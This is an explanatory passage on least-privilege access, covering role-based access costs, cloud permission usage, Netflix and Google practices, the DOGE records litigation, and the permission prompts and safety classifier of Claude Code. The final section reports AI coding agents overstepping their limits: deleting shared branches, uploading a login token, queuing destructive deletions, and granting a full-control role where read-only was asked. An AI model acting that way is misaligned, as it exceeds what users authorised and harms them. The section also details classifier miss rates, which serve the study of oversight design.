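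Software can suggest roles by grouping people who already have similar permissions, and the investment bank had licensed a product that did this. Sinclair and colleagues doubted that the groups would match real jobs. If a department has copied its largest set of permissions for years, there is also a risk that the software will find that set and turn it into an official role.

O’Connor and Loomis (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*, estimated the costs and savings in a study for NIST. They interviewed experts and surveyed the managers responsible for access at large organisations. The companies that took part employed 2 million people, or 4.5% of those working in organisations with more than 500 employees. O’Connor and Loomis compared roles with older methods, such as listing the permitted users of each resource, and valued the hours saved at average wages. Their estimates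 in 2009 dollars were:

| | Per employee | Firm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **One-time cost** | | |
| Business managers' time | $132.28 | $1,322,800 |
| IT staff time | $69.37 | $693,700 |
| Software and outside services | $39.36 | $393,600 |
| Total | $241.01 | $2,410,000 |
| **Yearly saving** | | |
| Maintaining and certifying access rules | $110.74 | $1,107,400 |
| Less waiting for access | $29.80 | $298,000 |
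| Less work for administrators | $2.38 | $23,800 |
| Total | $142.92 | $1,429,200 |

Putting roles in place took about 18 months on average. At these rates, the savings would then repay the cost in about 20 months. Business managers' time was the largest expense, since only they could explain what each job involved. O’Connor and Loomis estimated that between 1994 and 2009, using roles saved the United States $11.1 billion and cost $5.0 billion, for a net benefit of $6.1 billion.

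Roles reduced waiting by only about half an hour per employee per year. That average includes everyone who stayed in the same job, so the benefit to new and transferred staff was probably much larger.

All the savings in the table are staff time. A company could save that time even if its roles gave employees far more access than their jobs required, so the study is good evidence that roles make access cheaper to manage, but not that they make it narrower. NIST also had a stake in the result, because it had developed the standard model of roles and the study attributed $1.1 billion of the benefit to its work.

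Managers in the survey used roles to control access mostly where jobs were well defined. Roles were the main method for 56% of human resources systems but only 20% of web services. O'Connor and Loomis concluded that for some users and permissions, defining and maintaining roles would always cost too much. A worker who moves between many systems is likely to be one of those users.

### How much of their access people and programs use

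The investment bank had to ask employees what access they needed. Companies that rent computing from a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), can often check what an account has done, because the provider records much of the account's activity. Many of these accounts belong to programs, which need permissions to read files or start other machines.

Developers have little reason to keep those permissions narrow. Travis McPeak, then a security engineer at Netflix, wrote in the summary of a 2018 talk that companies reward developers for shipping products, so developers work fast and use wildcards, which allow every action of a given kind. Developers may also not know which permissions a program needs, or may misunderstand the language for writing access rules, according to *Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies*, a paper on trimming AWS permissions.

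The most quoted figure, that cloud accounts use 1% of their permissions, comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments. The report recommended a product that Microsoft was selling to find and remove unused permissions.

The 1% figure depends heavily on a small number of very broad settings. More than half of the accounts were "super admins", which could do anything to any resource. The cloud platforms had over 40,000 permissions between them, so a super admin who used 400 different ones would have used only about 1%. More than 60% of accounts had used no permissions in the previous 90 days. The figure shows that companies gave out complete control freely and left abandoned accounts in place. It doesn't mean that a typical busy employee could work with a hundredth of their access.

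Other vendors report similarly low use of permissions. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of accounts used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* found that the share used was 2% across 209 million accounts. In 2022, the security company Permiso put the share at 5.3% across users and roles, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud apps still demand way more privileges than they use*.

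Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million office workers, who used 4% of them in 90 days. Oso and its partner Cyera, which both sell security products, analysed the data, and Oso published the figure as a warning that AI agents would inherit the other 96%. Workers who used any permission used 17% of theirs, so much of the unused access belonged to people who never touched the application.

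Oso's way of counting can make use look higher because a worker who may read 1,000 documents and opens one has fully used the permission to read. Counting by record gives a lower figure, with workers opening only 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. The sample consisted of companies that already paid for tools to manage access, and Oso acknowledged that it covered only part of the market.

The main academic figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which examined 447,238 workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Workflows are scripts that automatically test or package code when somebody changes it. The paper found that 99.8% were over-privileged because they could change the stored code as well as read it. Nearly all of the 213,854 projects allowed this, so the likely explanation is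 a default setting that few developers changed.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, October 2026) cites the 1% and the 99.8% together as evidence that organisations rarely achieve least privilege. Both figures support that conclusion, but Microsoft measured the share of permissions that accounts used, while the GitHub researchers measured the share of workflows with more access than they should have had. A workflow with one unnecessary right counts as over-privileged even if it uses all the others.

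### Why an unused permission may still be needed

Ninety days is a short time to judge what a job requires. Suppose an employee needs a certain permission once a year on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that they don't use it in a given 90 days is

e^(−90/365) ≈ 78%.

A 90-day test would wrongly label nearly four-fifths of such permissions as surplus. Watching for a year reduces the share to 37% but leaves truly surplus permissions in place for that long.

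More elaborate measures can make rare permissions look even less important. Moolrajani (2023), in *Reducing AWS Permission Explosion*, scored each permission by multiplying the share of days on which people used it by the share of holders who used it. In the example role, half of the permissions were unused, but the overall measure of under-use was 93%. If one administrator in ten used a permission on one day in 90, it would score

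1/90 × 1/10 ≈ 0.1%.

A permission with a low score could be the one for restoring a failed database. The score doesn't measure what would happen if nobody had that permission when the database failed.

Usage records are also incomplete. Security Boulevard's *Least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021) pointed out that AWS did not log many actions, so rules generated from its logs could leave out vital permissions.

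The bank's review removed 30 to 50% of most employees' permissions, and that already left many people unable to work properly. Oso found that workers who used any of their permissions left 83% unused. The two groups of workers may have differed a great deal, but the bank would probably have caused more disruption if it had removed every permission its staff had not used in 90 days.

Whether to remove a rarely used permission therefore depends on how quickly people can get it back. Someone who needs it once a year loses little time if restoring it takes five minutes. But if restoring it takes three days and they need it to repair a payment system, a single delay could cost more money than the permission would ever have put at risk.

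### Automatic removal at Netflix

Netflix, which runs much of its software on AWS, made permissions quick to restore before it removed them on a large scale. McPeak helped develop Repokid, the program that removes them, and explains it in *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018).

Each new application at Netflix receives its own role with a standard set of mostly harmless permissions. The security team reviews only requests for unusual or dangerous ones. AWS supplies data on which permissions the application uses, and after a set period a tool called Repokid removes the unused ones from the role. If this breaks the application, staff can restore the earlier version at the push of a button.

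Developers who want a permission back now have a quick conversation with the security team instead of going through a formal review. The team can grant requests readily because Repokid will remove the permission again if the developers don't use it. An application that nobody uses any more eventually loses all its permissions. This closes a serious gap, because developers have usually stopped installing security updates on such applications.

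The growth formula from the NSA case shows why permissions don't build up again under this system. In that example, 30 new grants a month lasted 50 months each on average, so the number of holders settled at 1,500. Suppose 20 of the 30 grants are for work that soon ends, and the organisation withdraws those after three months. The number of holders then settles at

10 × 50 + 20 × 3 = 560.

The organisation still approves as many requests as before, but it no longer keeps permissions that nobody uses, and no manager has to review them.

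Netflix's system for removing permissions required a separate role for each application, reliable data on use, and tools for reversing mistakes. Developers could also postpone or block a removal. Netflix later built ConsoleMe, a self-service site that took permission requests across hundreds of AWS accounts and could apply low-risk ones automatically, according to AWS's *Untangling multi-account management with ConsoleMe*.

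Repokid would break applications that need a permission only occasionally, so the security team has to identify these and review them by hand. McPeak told Farrow that there were relatively few. Most programs do much the same thing every day, so their past use is a good guide to what they will need, but this would be less true of the bank employees who changed jobs several times a year.

McPeak also said that the method eventually produces "perfect least-privilege policies", because an application keeps only the permissions it has used. That claim is too strong. *Comparison to other tools*, part of the documentation for a related program called Policy Sentry, pointed out that one of Repokid's data sources recorded only which AWS services an application had used. With that data alone, Repokid could let an application that had only read stored files keep permission to delete them.

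Netflix restricted people less tightly than programs. tl;dr sec's *Netflix’s Layered Approach to Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise*, a set of notes on a talk by two Netflix engineers, reports that whole classes of users shared one role, so some had more access than they needed. The engineers hoped to give each user a separate role. The security team tried not to refuse developers anything. It gave those with unusually broad needs their own AWS account, where they could do as they liked without affecting the rest of the company.

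None of these accounts gives the number of permissions Netflix removed or the number of applications it broke. Most of the evidence that the system worked comes from the engineers who built it.

### How Google replaced direct access

Google set out to restrict what people could access, including the engineers who keep its services running. Each service has a production role whose members can read, change or delete the service's data and run programs as the service. Engineers used to be permanent members of these roles.

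In a 2019 talk, two Google engineers, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, showed how the risk grows with the number of staff. A team that keeps a service running day and night needs about 14 people, so 100 services need 1,400. If each person has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one is about 1.4% for a single team. For all 1,400 engineers, it is

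1 − 0.999^1400 ≈ 75%.

The mistake can be as small as typing the wrong name when shutting down a group of machines.

Google's answer was a rule that every change to a running service must be made by automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited emergency override. Engineers now send most commands to a safe proxy, a program that stands between them and the servers. Google explained the steps in a case study:

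1. The engineer types the usual command with a short prefix that directs it to the proxy.
2. The proxy records the command and checks whether this engineer may run it.
3. If the command is risky, the proxy waits until a second authorised person approves it.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the result.

The servers refuse direct connections except in an emergency. The proxy can also limit how fast a change spreads, so that a mistaken restart affects only a few machines before someone notices.

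The proxy does not cover every task. *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024, explains that an engineer who needs a role's full powers can request temporary membership. The engineer gives a reason, another authorised person approves the request, and the membership usually ends within a day.

The hardest permission to withdraw was access to SSH, a tool that lets someone run any command on a remote computer. Engineers relied on it to find faults, teach new staff and recover from disasters when other tools had failed. Google first routed SSH through a central system that logged its use. It then gave teams that always ran the same few commands a tool limited to those commands. Teams that couldn't predict their commands got a proxy that checks each one against rules, and a colleague can approve commands the rules don't cover.

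This avoids the main difficulty of applying least privilege to varied work, which is listing the necessary permissions in advance. The engineer can still do something unexpected but has to convince one other person first. A few teams that work on basic infrastructure keep full SSH access, which also requires a colleague's approval. An engineer can use it without approval only if Google has locked itself out of its own systems, and the keys for that emergency are stored offline.

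The proxies cost money to run, and a mistake in their rules can block legitimate work. If a proxy fails, engineers may be unable to reach the systems behind it, so Google runs several copies. Some engineers resisted because they wanted to connect directly. Google reduced the resistance by working with them to make sure the emergency override would give them access when they needed it.

Besides stopping spies and thieves, Google had another reason to accept these costs, which was to reduce outages. It estimated that the new rule could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it examined. Czapiński and Wolafka said that the savings from fewer outages were significantly larger than the cost of adopting the system, though they gave no amounts. The teams that put up with the delays therefore also had fewer outages to repair.

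Temporary access could still have become routine, as the override did in Norwegian hospitals. Google tries to prevent this by asking, after each use, why the engineer needed it. If a tool lacked a function, staff can add it, and the next engineer with the same problem won't have to request access. Czapiński and Wolafka also recommended tracking how many people belong to production groups and how often staff use emergency procedures when there is no emergency.

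According to Google, temporary grants for its most sensitive roles are now so rare that a security team can examine every one. The company has not published the numbers, and its claim covers only some of its systems. In 2024 some services had still not adopted the strictest controls. Google also let developers skip the usual code review for early experiments that involved no sensitive data, because the review could slow them down.

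A bank could use the same method even for software it had bought, since a proxy can control a program that the bank cannot modify. But someone would have to write and maintain the rules for each system, and the retail bank in the Dartmouth study had nearly 22,000 applications.

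## The dispute over DOGE's access to federal records

In early 2025 the US government gave small teams of newly hired technical staff access to payment, personnel and benefit records that cover nearly everyone in the country. The teams were part of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created on his first day in office to modernise federal technology and make the government more efficient. Unions and other groups sued to stop the access. Banks and hospitals mostly settle in private what a job requires, if they settle it at all, but in these cases both sides had to argue before judges about whether people sent to look for problems can say beforehand which records they need.

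### The test of need and the orders for access

The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts to whom a federal agency may disclose a person's records. One exception covers the agency's own employees "who have a need for the record in the performance of their duties", which is similar to the need-to-know rule for classified information. In *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, Judge Robert King described the strict internal rules that the Social Security Administration (SSA) had built on this exception. The agency applied least privilege, required background checks and training before it granted access, and anonymised data whenever it could.

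Trump's order creating DOGE, by contrast, required each agency to set up a DOGE team of at least four employees and to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems. A second order, on 20 March 2025, called for an end to "information silos". It required agency heads to give designated officials the same full access for finding waste, fraud and abuse, and to let agencies share and combine their unclassified records. The reasoning resembled the argument for sharing intelligence after September 11.

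Congress had also feared the combining of records when it passed the Privacy Act. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Sparkle Sooknanan wrote that several agencies had built a central database of citizens' private information, including Social Security numbers and citizenship status, and that Congress had put protections in place decades earlier to prevent this kind of centralisation. Both of Trump's orders applied only as far as the law allowed, so the courts still had to decide what "need" meant.

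### What the teams could open

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service runs the systems that pay most of the federal government's bills. According to the *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026), the department's top career official, David Lebryk, resisted requests for access to the data before he was pushed out. *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data in three payment systems in January and February 2025. For a time the employee could also create, modify and delete data in one of them, because the bureau had mistakenly allowed it. GAO found no evidence that the employee changed anything.

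The bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls that GAO checked. It gave the employee a laptop without first getting the employee to agree to its security rules. The employee later sent unencrypted payment information to a DOGE team at another agency without approval, and the bureau had not set its software to block such messages. A second employee had indirect access that no log recorded, so GAO could not yet establish what that person had seen. FedScoop reported that one of the staff left without being told about, or agreeing to, the duty to protect the data after leaving.

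Two other agencies granted access in even broader terms. The Education Department's chief information officer authorised access to all the department's unclassified systems and data. The acting head of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, asked for DOGE staff to be made "admins".

DOGE's team at the Social Security Administration (SSA) had 11 members, five of them temporary appointees and six on loan from other agencies. Career officials resigned rather than give the team the access it wanted, and a new acting head granted it in February 2025. The records included bank accounts, tax information and medical histories. Judges disagreed about how unusual this level of access was. Judge Julius Richardson wrote that dozens of other SSA employees had the same level. In an earlier opinion, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social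 Security Access Restrictions* (2025), Judge King wrote that it exceeded what the agency allowed "all but the few most experienced and trusted SSA employees". They can both be right, because a few dozen people are a tiny share of a large agency's staff.

### The argument for looking first

Richardson stated the government's position best in *American Federation of Teachers v. Scott Bessent* (2025), the Fourth Circuit's decision on DOGE's access to records at the Treasury, the Education Department and the personnel office. He reasoned that employees with broader duties need broader access. He gave the example of a consultant hired to make a library run better. The trouble might be a slow borrower database, badly arranged shelves or embezzlement, and she can't tell which until she has looked into all of them, so it would be backwards to make her name the records she needs before letting her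 in. He wrote that requiring this of DOGE staff would demand "something just short of clairvoyance".

The argument for broad access is stronger for finding fraud than for modernising software. An engineer can learn a great deal from a system's design without reading anyone's file. A fraud investigator may be looking for a pattern nobody has described, often by comparing files for the first time. If investigators must describe a fraud before they can see the records, they will find only the kinds the agency already suspects.

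Richardson also thought that judges were poorly suited to decide how much access each worker needed. The trial judge, Deborah Boardman, had accepted that the personnel office's chief information officer needed unlimited access to its systems. Richardson saw no reason for a court to distinguish that officer's needs from those of other senior technologists.

His own opinion contains some evidence against the argument. In its request for one DOGE employee, Thomas Krause, the Treasury described a project to make sure every payment carried an account symbol and a code for the type of transaction. It said this and other projects required him to review source code and sensitive payment data. The Treasury could therefore name at least some of the tasks, and the data they required, in advance.

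Richardson's reading also makes the test of need a weak limit on access. If broad duties justify broad access, an agency can widen anyone's access by rewriting the job description, and a duty to "improve the efficiency of the agency" would justify reading almost anything.

### The argument for anonymised data first

The challengers pointed out that SSA employees had upgraded systems and looked for fraud long before DOGE arrived, under least privilege and with largely anonymised data. According to King's summary of the evidence in his dissent, SSA never gave a clear or consistent reason why DOGE staff could not do the same, and at most suggested that the work might take longer.

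Judge Ellen Hollander, who heard the SSA case in Maryland, turned this argument into a procedure. Her April 2025 injunction, which was meant to last while the case continued, let trained and vetted DOGE staff use all the anonymised data. It also let them see particular records that were not anonymised if they needed them for legitimate work. Under such a rule, Richardson's consultant could enter the library and count the missing books, but would have to ask for the borrowers' names.

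How well this works depends on what the team is looking for. Suppose it draws a random sample of 10,000 from the nearly 72 million people who receive benefits through SSA. An error that affects 1 person in 100 will turn up about 100 times, which is plenty. A fraud that affects 1 in 100,000 involves about 720 people, and the chance that the sample contains even one of them is

1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 10%.

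To find rare fraud, the DOGE team has to search every record, but it can do so without names. The agency can replace each Social Security number with a random code that stays the same in every file. The team could still notice a bank account that receives fifty people's benefits, and then ask for those people's identities.

Coded data has drawbacks. A birth date and birthplace can identify a person even without a name. The team can't see misspelled names, which often explain why two records don't match. Before the team can compare the records with an outside list, such as a state's register of deaths, someone inside the agency has to add the codes to that list. These problems slow the work, but agency employees who already have access can handle most of them.

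### How the courts ruled

The two cases moved through the courts together:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2025 | Hollander temporarily bars the SSA team from personal records |
| 24 March 2025 | Boardman issues an injunction covering the Treasury, Education Department and personnel office |
| 7 April 2025 | A Fourth Circuit panel suspends Boardman's injunction |
| 17 April 2025 | Hollander replaces her first order with an injunction |
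| 6 June 2025 | The Supreme Court suspends Hollander's injunction |
| 12 August 2025 | The Fourth Circuit panel cancels Boardman's injunction, 2 to 1 |
| 10 April 2026 | The full Fourth Circuit cancels Hollander's injunction, 9 to 6 |

Both trial judges concluded that the access probably broke the Privacy Act because the government had not shown a need for it. The higher courts mostly decided on other grounds.

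In the August 2025 decision, Richardson treated need as one of several issues on which the challengers had to win. He gave the example of a plaintiff with a 75% chance on each of five independent issues, who has only about a 24% chance of winning all five. He expressly declined to hold that the DOGE staff's access met the test of need, and found only that the challengers were unlikely to win on every issue. King dissented, calling the access "sudden, unfettered, unprecedented, and apparently unnecessary" and accusing the majority of raising the legal standard.

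The Supreme Court's order in the Social Security case listed the usual factors for suspending an injunction and concluded that the agency could give the DOGE team access "in order for those members to do their work". It did not discuss anonymised data or explain how narrower access would have hindered that work. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*, the dissenters argued that the government had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

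In April 2026, a majority of the full Fourth Circuit rejected Richardson's multiplication and his view that the challengers had probably suffered no injury. The government had argued that it didn't matter which employees saw a record, since the challengers accepted that other SSA staff could read it. Judge Toby Heytens replied that a psychiatrist who gives a patient's private journal to the office janitor harms the patient, even though the psychiatrist and the janitor work in the same office.

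Heytens nevertheless voted to cancel the injunction, because the harm he saw could be repaired later with money or an order to delete the data. Two judges joined him on this point. Six others also voted to cancel it, mainly because they considered themselves bound by the Supreme Court's order. King and five colleagues would have kept the injunction.

No appeals court has settled whether the teams needed the records. Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026) reported that the Fourth Circuit declined to rehear the Treasury case. The April ruling did not address the library argument.

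### What the government disclosed later

Heytens's remedy works only if somebody knows where the copies are. In January 2026 the government admitted that SSA did not fully know. It filed a notice correcting what it had told Hollander, which a lawyer for the challengers forwarded to the appeals court (Swift, *AFSCME v. SSA*, 2026). The main admissions concerned March 2025 and the months after it:

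- On 3 March a team member emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security and copied in a senior DOGE adviser. SSA believes that the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but it has been unable to open it.
- From 7 to 17 March, team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that SSA had not approved for this. SSA can't tell what they shared or whether the data is still there.
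- On 24 March, four days after Hollander's first order, a team member was still searching personal records. SSA ended the team's access around noon that day.
- SSA later gave two team members access to personal data despite the order. One never used it. SSA doesn't know whether the other, whose access lasted two months, viewed any personal data.
- Also on 24 March, a team member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. SSA has seen no evidence that the group received its data.

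The voter agreement is most relevant to whether the team needed its access. SSA had told the court that the team's purpose was to find fraud and waste in SSA's own programmes, and matching voter rolls is a different task. The agency learned of the agreement only in November 2025. If team members had needed to request particular records, anyone using SSA data to match voter rolls would have had to explain that purpose to someone else or lie about it.

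King concluded that the DOGE staff were "rogue actors whose activities are hidden from SSA itself", which would undermine the claim that they were ordinary employees doing the agency's work. The government argued in its *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order* (2026) that the lawsuit challenged the decision to grant access, so any later misuse was a separate matter. This may be legally correct, but how people used their access is some of the best evidence of whether they needed it.

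Two whistleblowers have made more serious allegations. Charles Borges, then SSA's chief data officer, reported in August 2025 that DOGE staff had copied the agency's main database of Social Security numbers to a cloud server that the agency did not oversee. The database covers more than 450 million numbers. Borges could not check whether anyone had taken the data because he had no access to the server. A second whistleblower reportedly alleged that a former DOGE engineer claimed to have copies of two databases, at least one on a thumb drive. These allegations are unproved, and Judge Harvie Wilkinson criticised King for discussing such claims before anyone had tested them. In November 2026 American Oversight sued SSA for related records, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database for every Social Security number* (2026).

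SSA said in April 2026 that the case was moot because every member of its DOGE team had left. It asked Judge Hollander to withdraw an order that let the challengers demand evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2026) refused in June, so more evidence may still emerge.

### Access for a task nobody has defined

Richardson was right that people exploring an unfamiliar system can't list in advance every record they will need. *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) quotes an SSA official who described the search for fraud there as "a maelstrom of topic A to topic G to topic C to topic Q".

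But people exploring a system can usually say whether they will need to change anything, when the survey should end and where they will keep their copies. Reviewing a payment system doesn't require permission to delete payments. Richardson himself thought the case for broad access was strongest during the initial survey, which is a reason to grant it for a few weeks and then ask what the team has learned. Google's engineers do something similar when they take on a production role for a day.

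The remaining question is whether asking for identified records would slow the work too much. Suppose, with invented costs, that each of the 11 SSA team members makes 200 requests a year and each request wastes $500 of time. The delays cost $1.1 million a year. If a leak of the main database did only $1 of damage for each of its 450 million numbers, it would cost $450 million. Standing access would then be worth granting only if the yearly chance of such a leak were below

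1.1 / 450 ≈ 0.24%,

or about 1 in 400. The government's side of the sum could be larger. If the requests also delayed the discovery of a $100 million-a-year fraud by a month, the threshold would rise to about 2%. The government would have had a much stronger case if it had offered figures of this kind.

When an agency can't judge in advance what access people need, it has to judge afterwards, from records of what they opened and copied. GAO tried to do this at six more agencies for *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026). Four reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems but did not give GAO enough information to determine how much access. The other two did not say which systems their teams could use. Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards,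 GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By September 2026, the Treasury's payment bureau had carried out none of the six recommendations GAO made in April.

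## Coding agents and the permission prompts their users switch off

A programmer who asks an AI agent to fix a bug can't say in advance which files and commands it will need, much as the DOGE teams couldn't list every record they would want. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before almost every action. Users approved nearly all the requests, and many switched the prompts off. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the prompts with a second AI model that judges each action. Claude Code is the best-measured case of people widening an AI agent's permissions, because Anthropic can count prompts, refusals and settings across its customers.

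### What the prompts were for

Claude Code normally works on the programmer's computer, under the programmer's account. It reads and edits files and runs shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A shell command can delete a folder, upload a file or log in to a company server, so an agent that is allowed to run any command can do nearly everything its user can.

Claude Code's original default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called "purposefully conservative", let the agent read files freely but made it ask before every file change or shell command. Users couldn't start a long task and walk away, because the agent would sit idle until they returned to answer the next prompt. A programmer who got 150 prompts a day and needed 20 seconds to understand each one would spend 50 minutes a day on careful review. "Every 10 seconds I have to click something,"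 said one programmer in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews and a survey.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, describes several ways to avoid the prompts:

| Option | What runs without asking | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Reading files | Frequent interruptions |
| Standing rules | Any command that matches a rule the user has written | A rule may cover far more than the user meant |
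| Sandbox | Commands inside an isolated area | Each new tool needs setting up, and many tasks need the network or the rest of the computer |
| Bypass | Almost everything | No protection unless the whole machine is isolated |

Of these options, only the sandbox limits what the agent can reach. It also takes the most work to maintain, while bypassing the prompts takes none.

### How users widened the agent's permissions

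In March 2026 users were approving 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reported how many people had found ways to avoid being asked:

- 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June.
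- 5% had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for all commands to a programming language such as Python.
- 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

A rule that allows every Python command is almost as broad as one that allows everything, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the people with rules, about half did. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff also let its coding agent run any command that began with "python".

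People also grant more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder reported on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without permission prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic pointed out that the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they were willing to refuse. But people also reject plans for being bad engineering, so the comparison is loose.

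Independent surveys give more direct evidence, though they rely on self-reports. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the code can't show them whether the agent read a password file or sent data elsewhere while it worked.

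The developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were less careful about approving actions. Seventy percent of them often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

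The prompts themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and linked 105 of them to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. Prompts also show a command rather than its effect, so a request to run a setup script looks routine even though approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found in a study of 16 people that 13 used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. That setting can cover every later use of a tool, whereas an override in Norwegian hospitals usually opened one patient's record.

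### The test with a planted command

Anthropic's strongest evidence against manual approval is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

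Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused, so both stopped 137 and both missed 110. Asking the testers to recheck everything the classifier allowed would have stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the drop, but people who approve prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

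The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, who might notice a command that would delete a year of their work. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the product, and its article doesn't list the commands or give the share of harmless commands that the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Even so, ordinary users would have to do several times better than the testers to match the classifier.

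People did much better in an independent experiment with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. People who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. Few of these actions were as dangerous as the commands in Anthropic's test, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But the result suggests that people can judge a dozen or so requests written in plain language.

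A second group in Yan's experiment, which wrote standing rules first, blocked fewer of the excessive actions, about 40%. Participants could choose to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. In a third group, an AI reviewer correctly referred all seven excessive actions to the users, who approved 46% of them. An automatic reviewer that passes difficult cases to a person is therefore still limited by that person's attention.

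### How the classifier decides

Anthropic calls its replacement for the prompts auto mode. It launched as a preview in March 2026 and became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. Later versions of the documentation make it the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Each action goes through up to three steps:

1. The user's rules and a list of harmless tools come first. Reading and searching files normally run at once. Narrow rules remain in force, but auto mode suspends rules as broad as "allow all Python".
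2. Most edits to files inside the project folder run without review, on the theory that the programmer can inspect and undo them later.
3. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and anything that uses the network.

The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve a command, and text planted by an outsider can't reach it directly. A separate program scans incoming text for prompt injection.

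The classifier's fast first stage gives a yes or no answer. Anything it flags goes to a slower second stage, which reasons about the action before deciding. The classifier treats what the user asked for as authorised and anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. If it blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary permission prompts return.

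Anthropic designed these rules around cases in which agents pursuing the user's goal went beyond what the user had allowed. In the company's internal log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, the parallel versions of a project, from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third attempted changes to a live database. Nobody had planted instructions in these cases.

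Anthropic later described three cases in which the classifier intervened. In the first, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public site. In the second, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of a cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Bank departments took a similar shortcut when they gave new employees a copy of a colleague's full set of permissions. An agent that sets up access for others can grant excess permissions as well as hold them.

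### Error rates and real sessions

In March Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cut the blocked ordinary actions to 0.4% but raised the missed overreaching ones to 17%. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to eliminate about 95% of the unnecessary blocks. Its users had made a similar trade-off when they wrote broad rules, accepting more risk for fewer interruptions.

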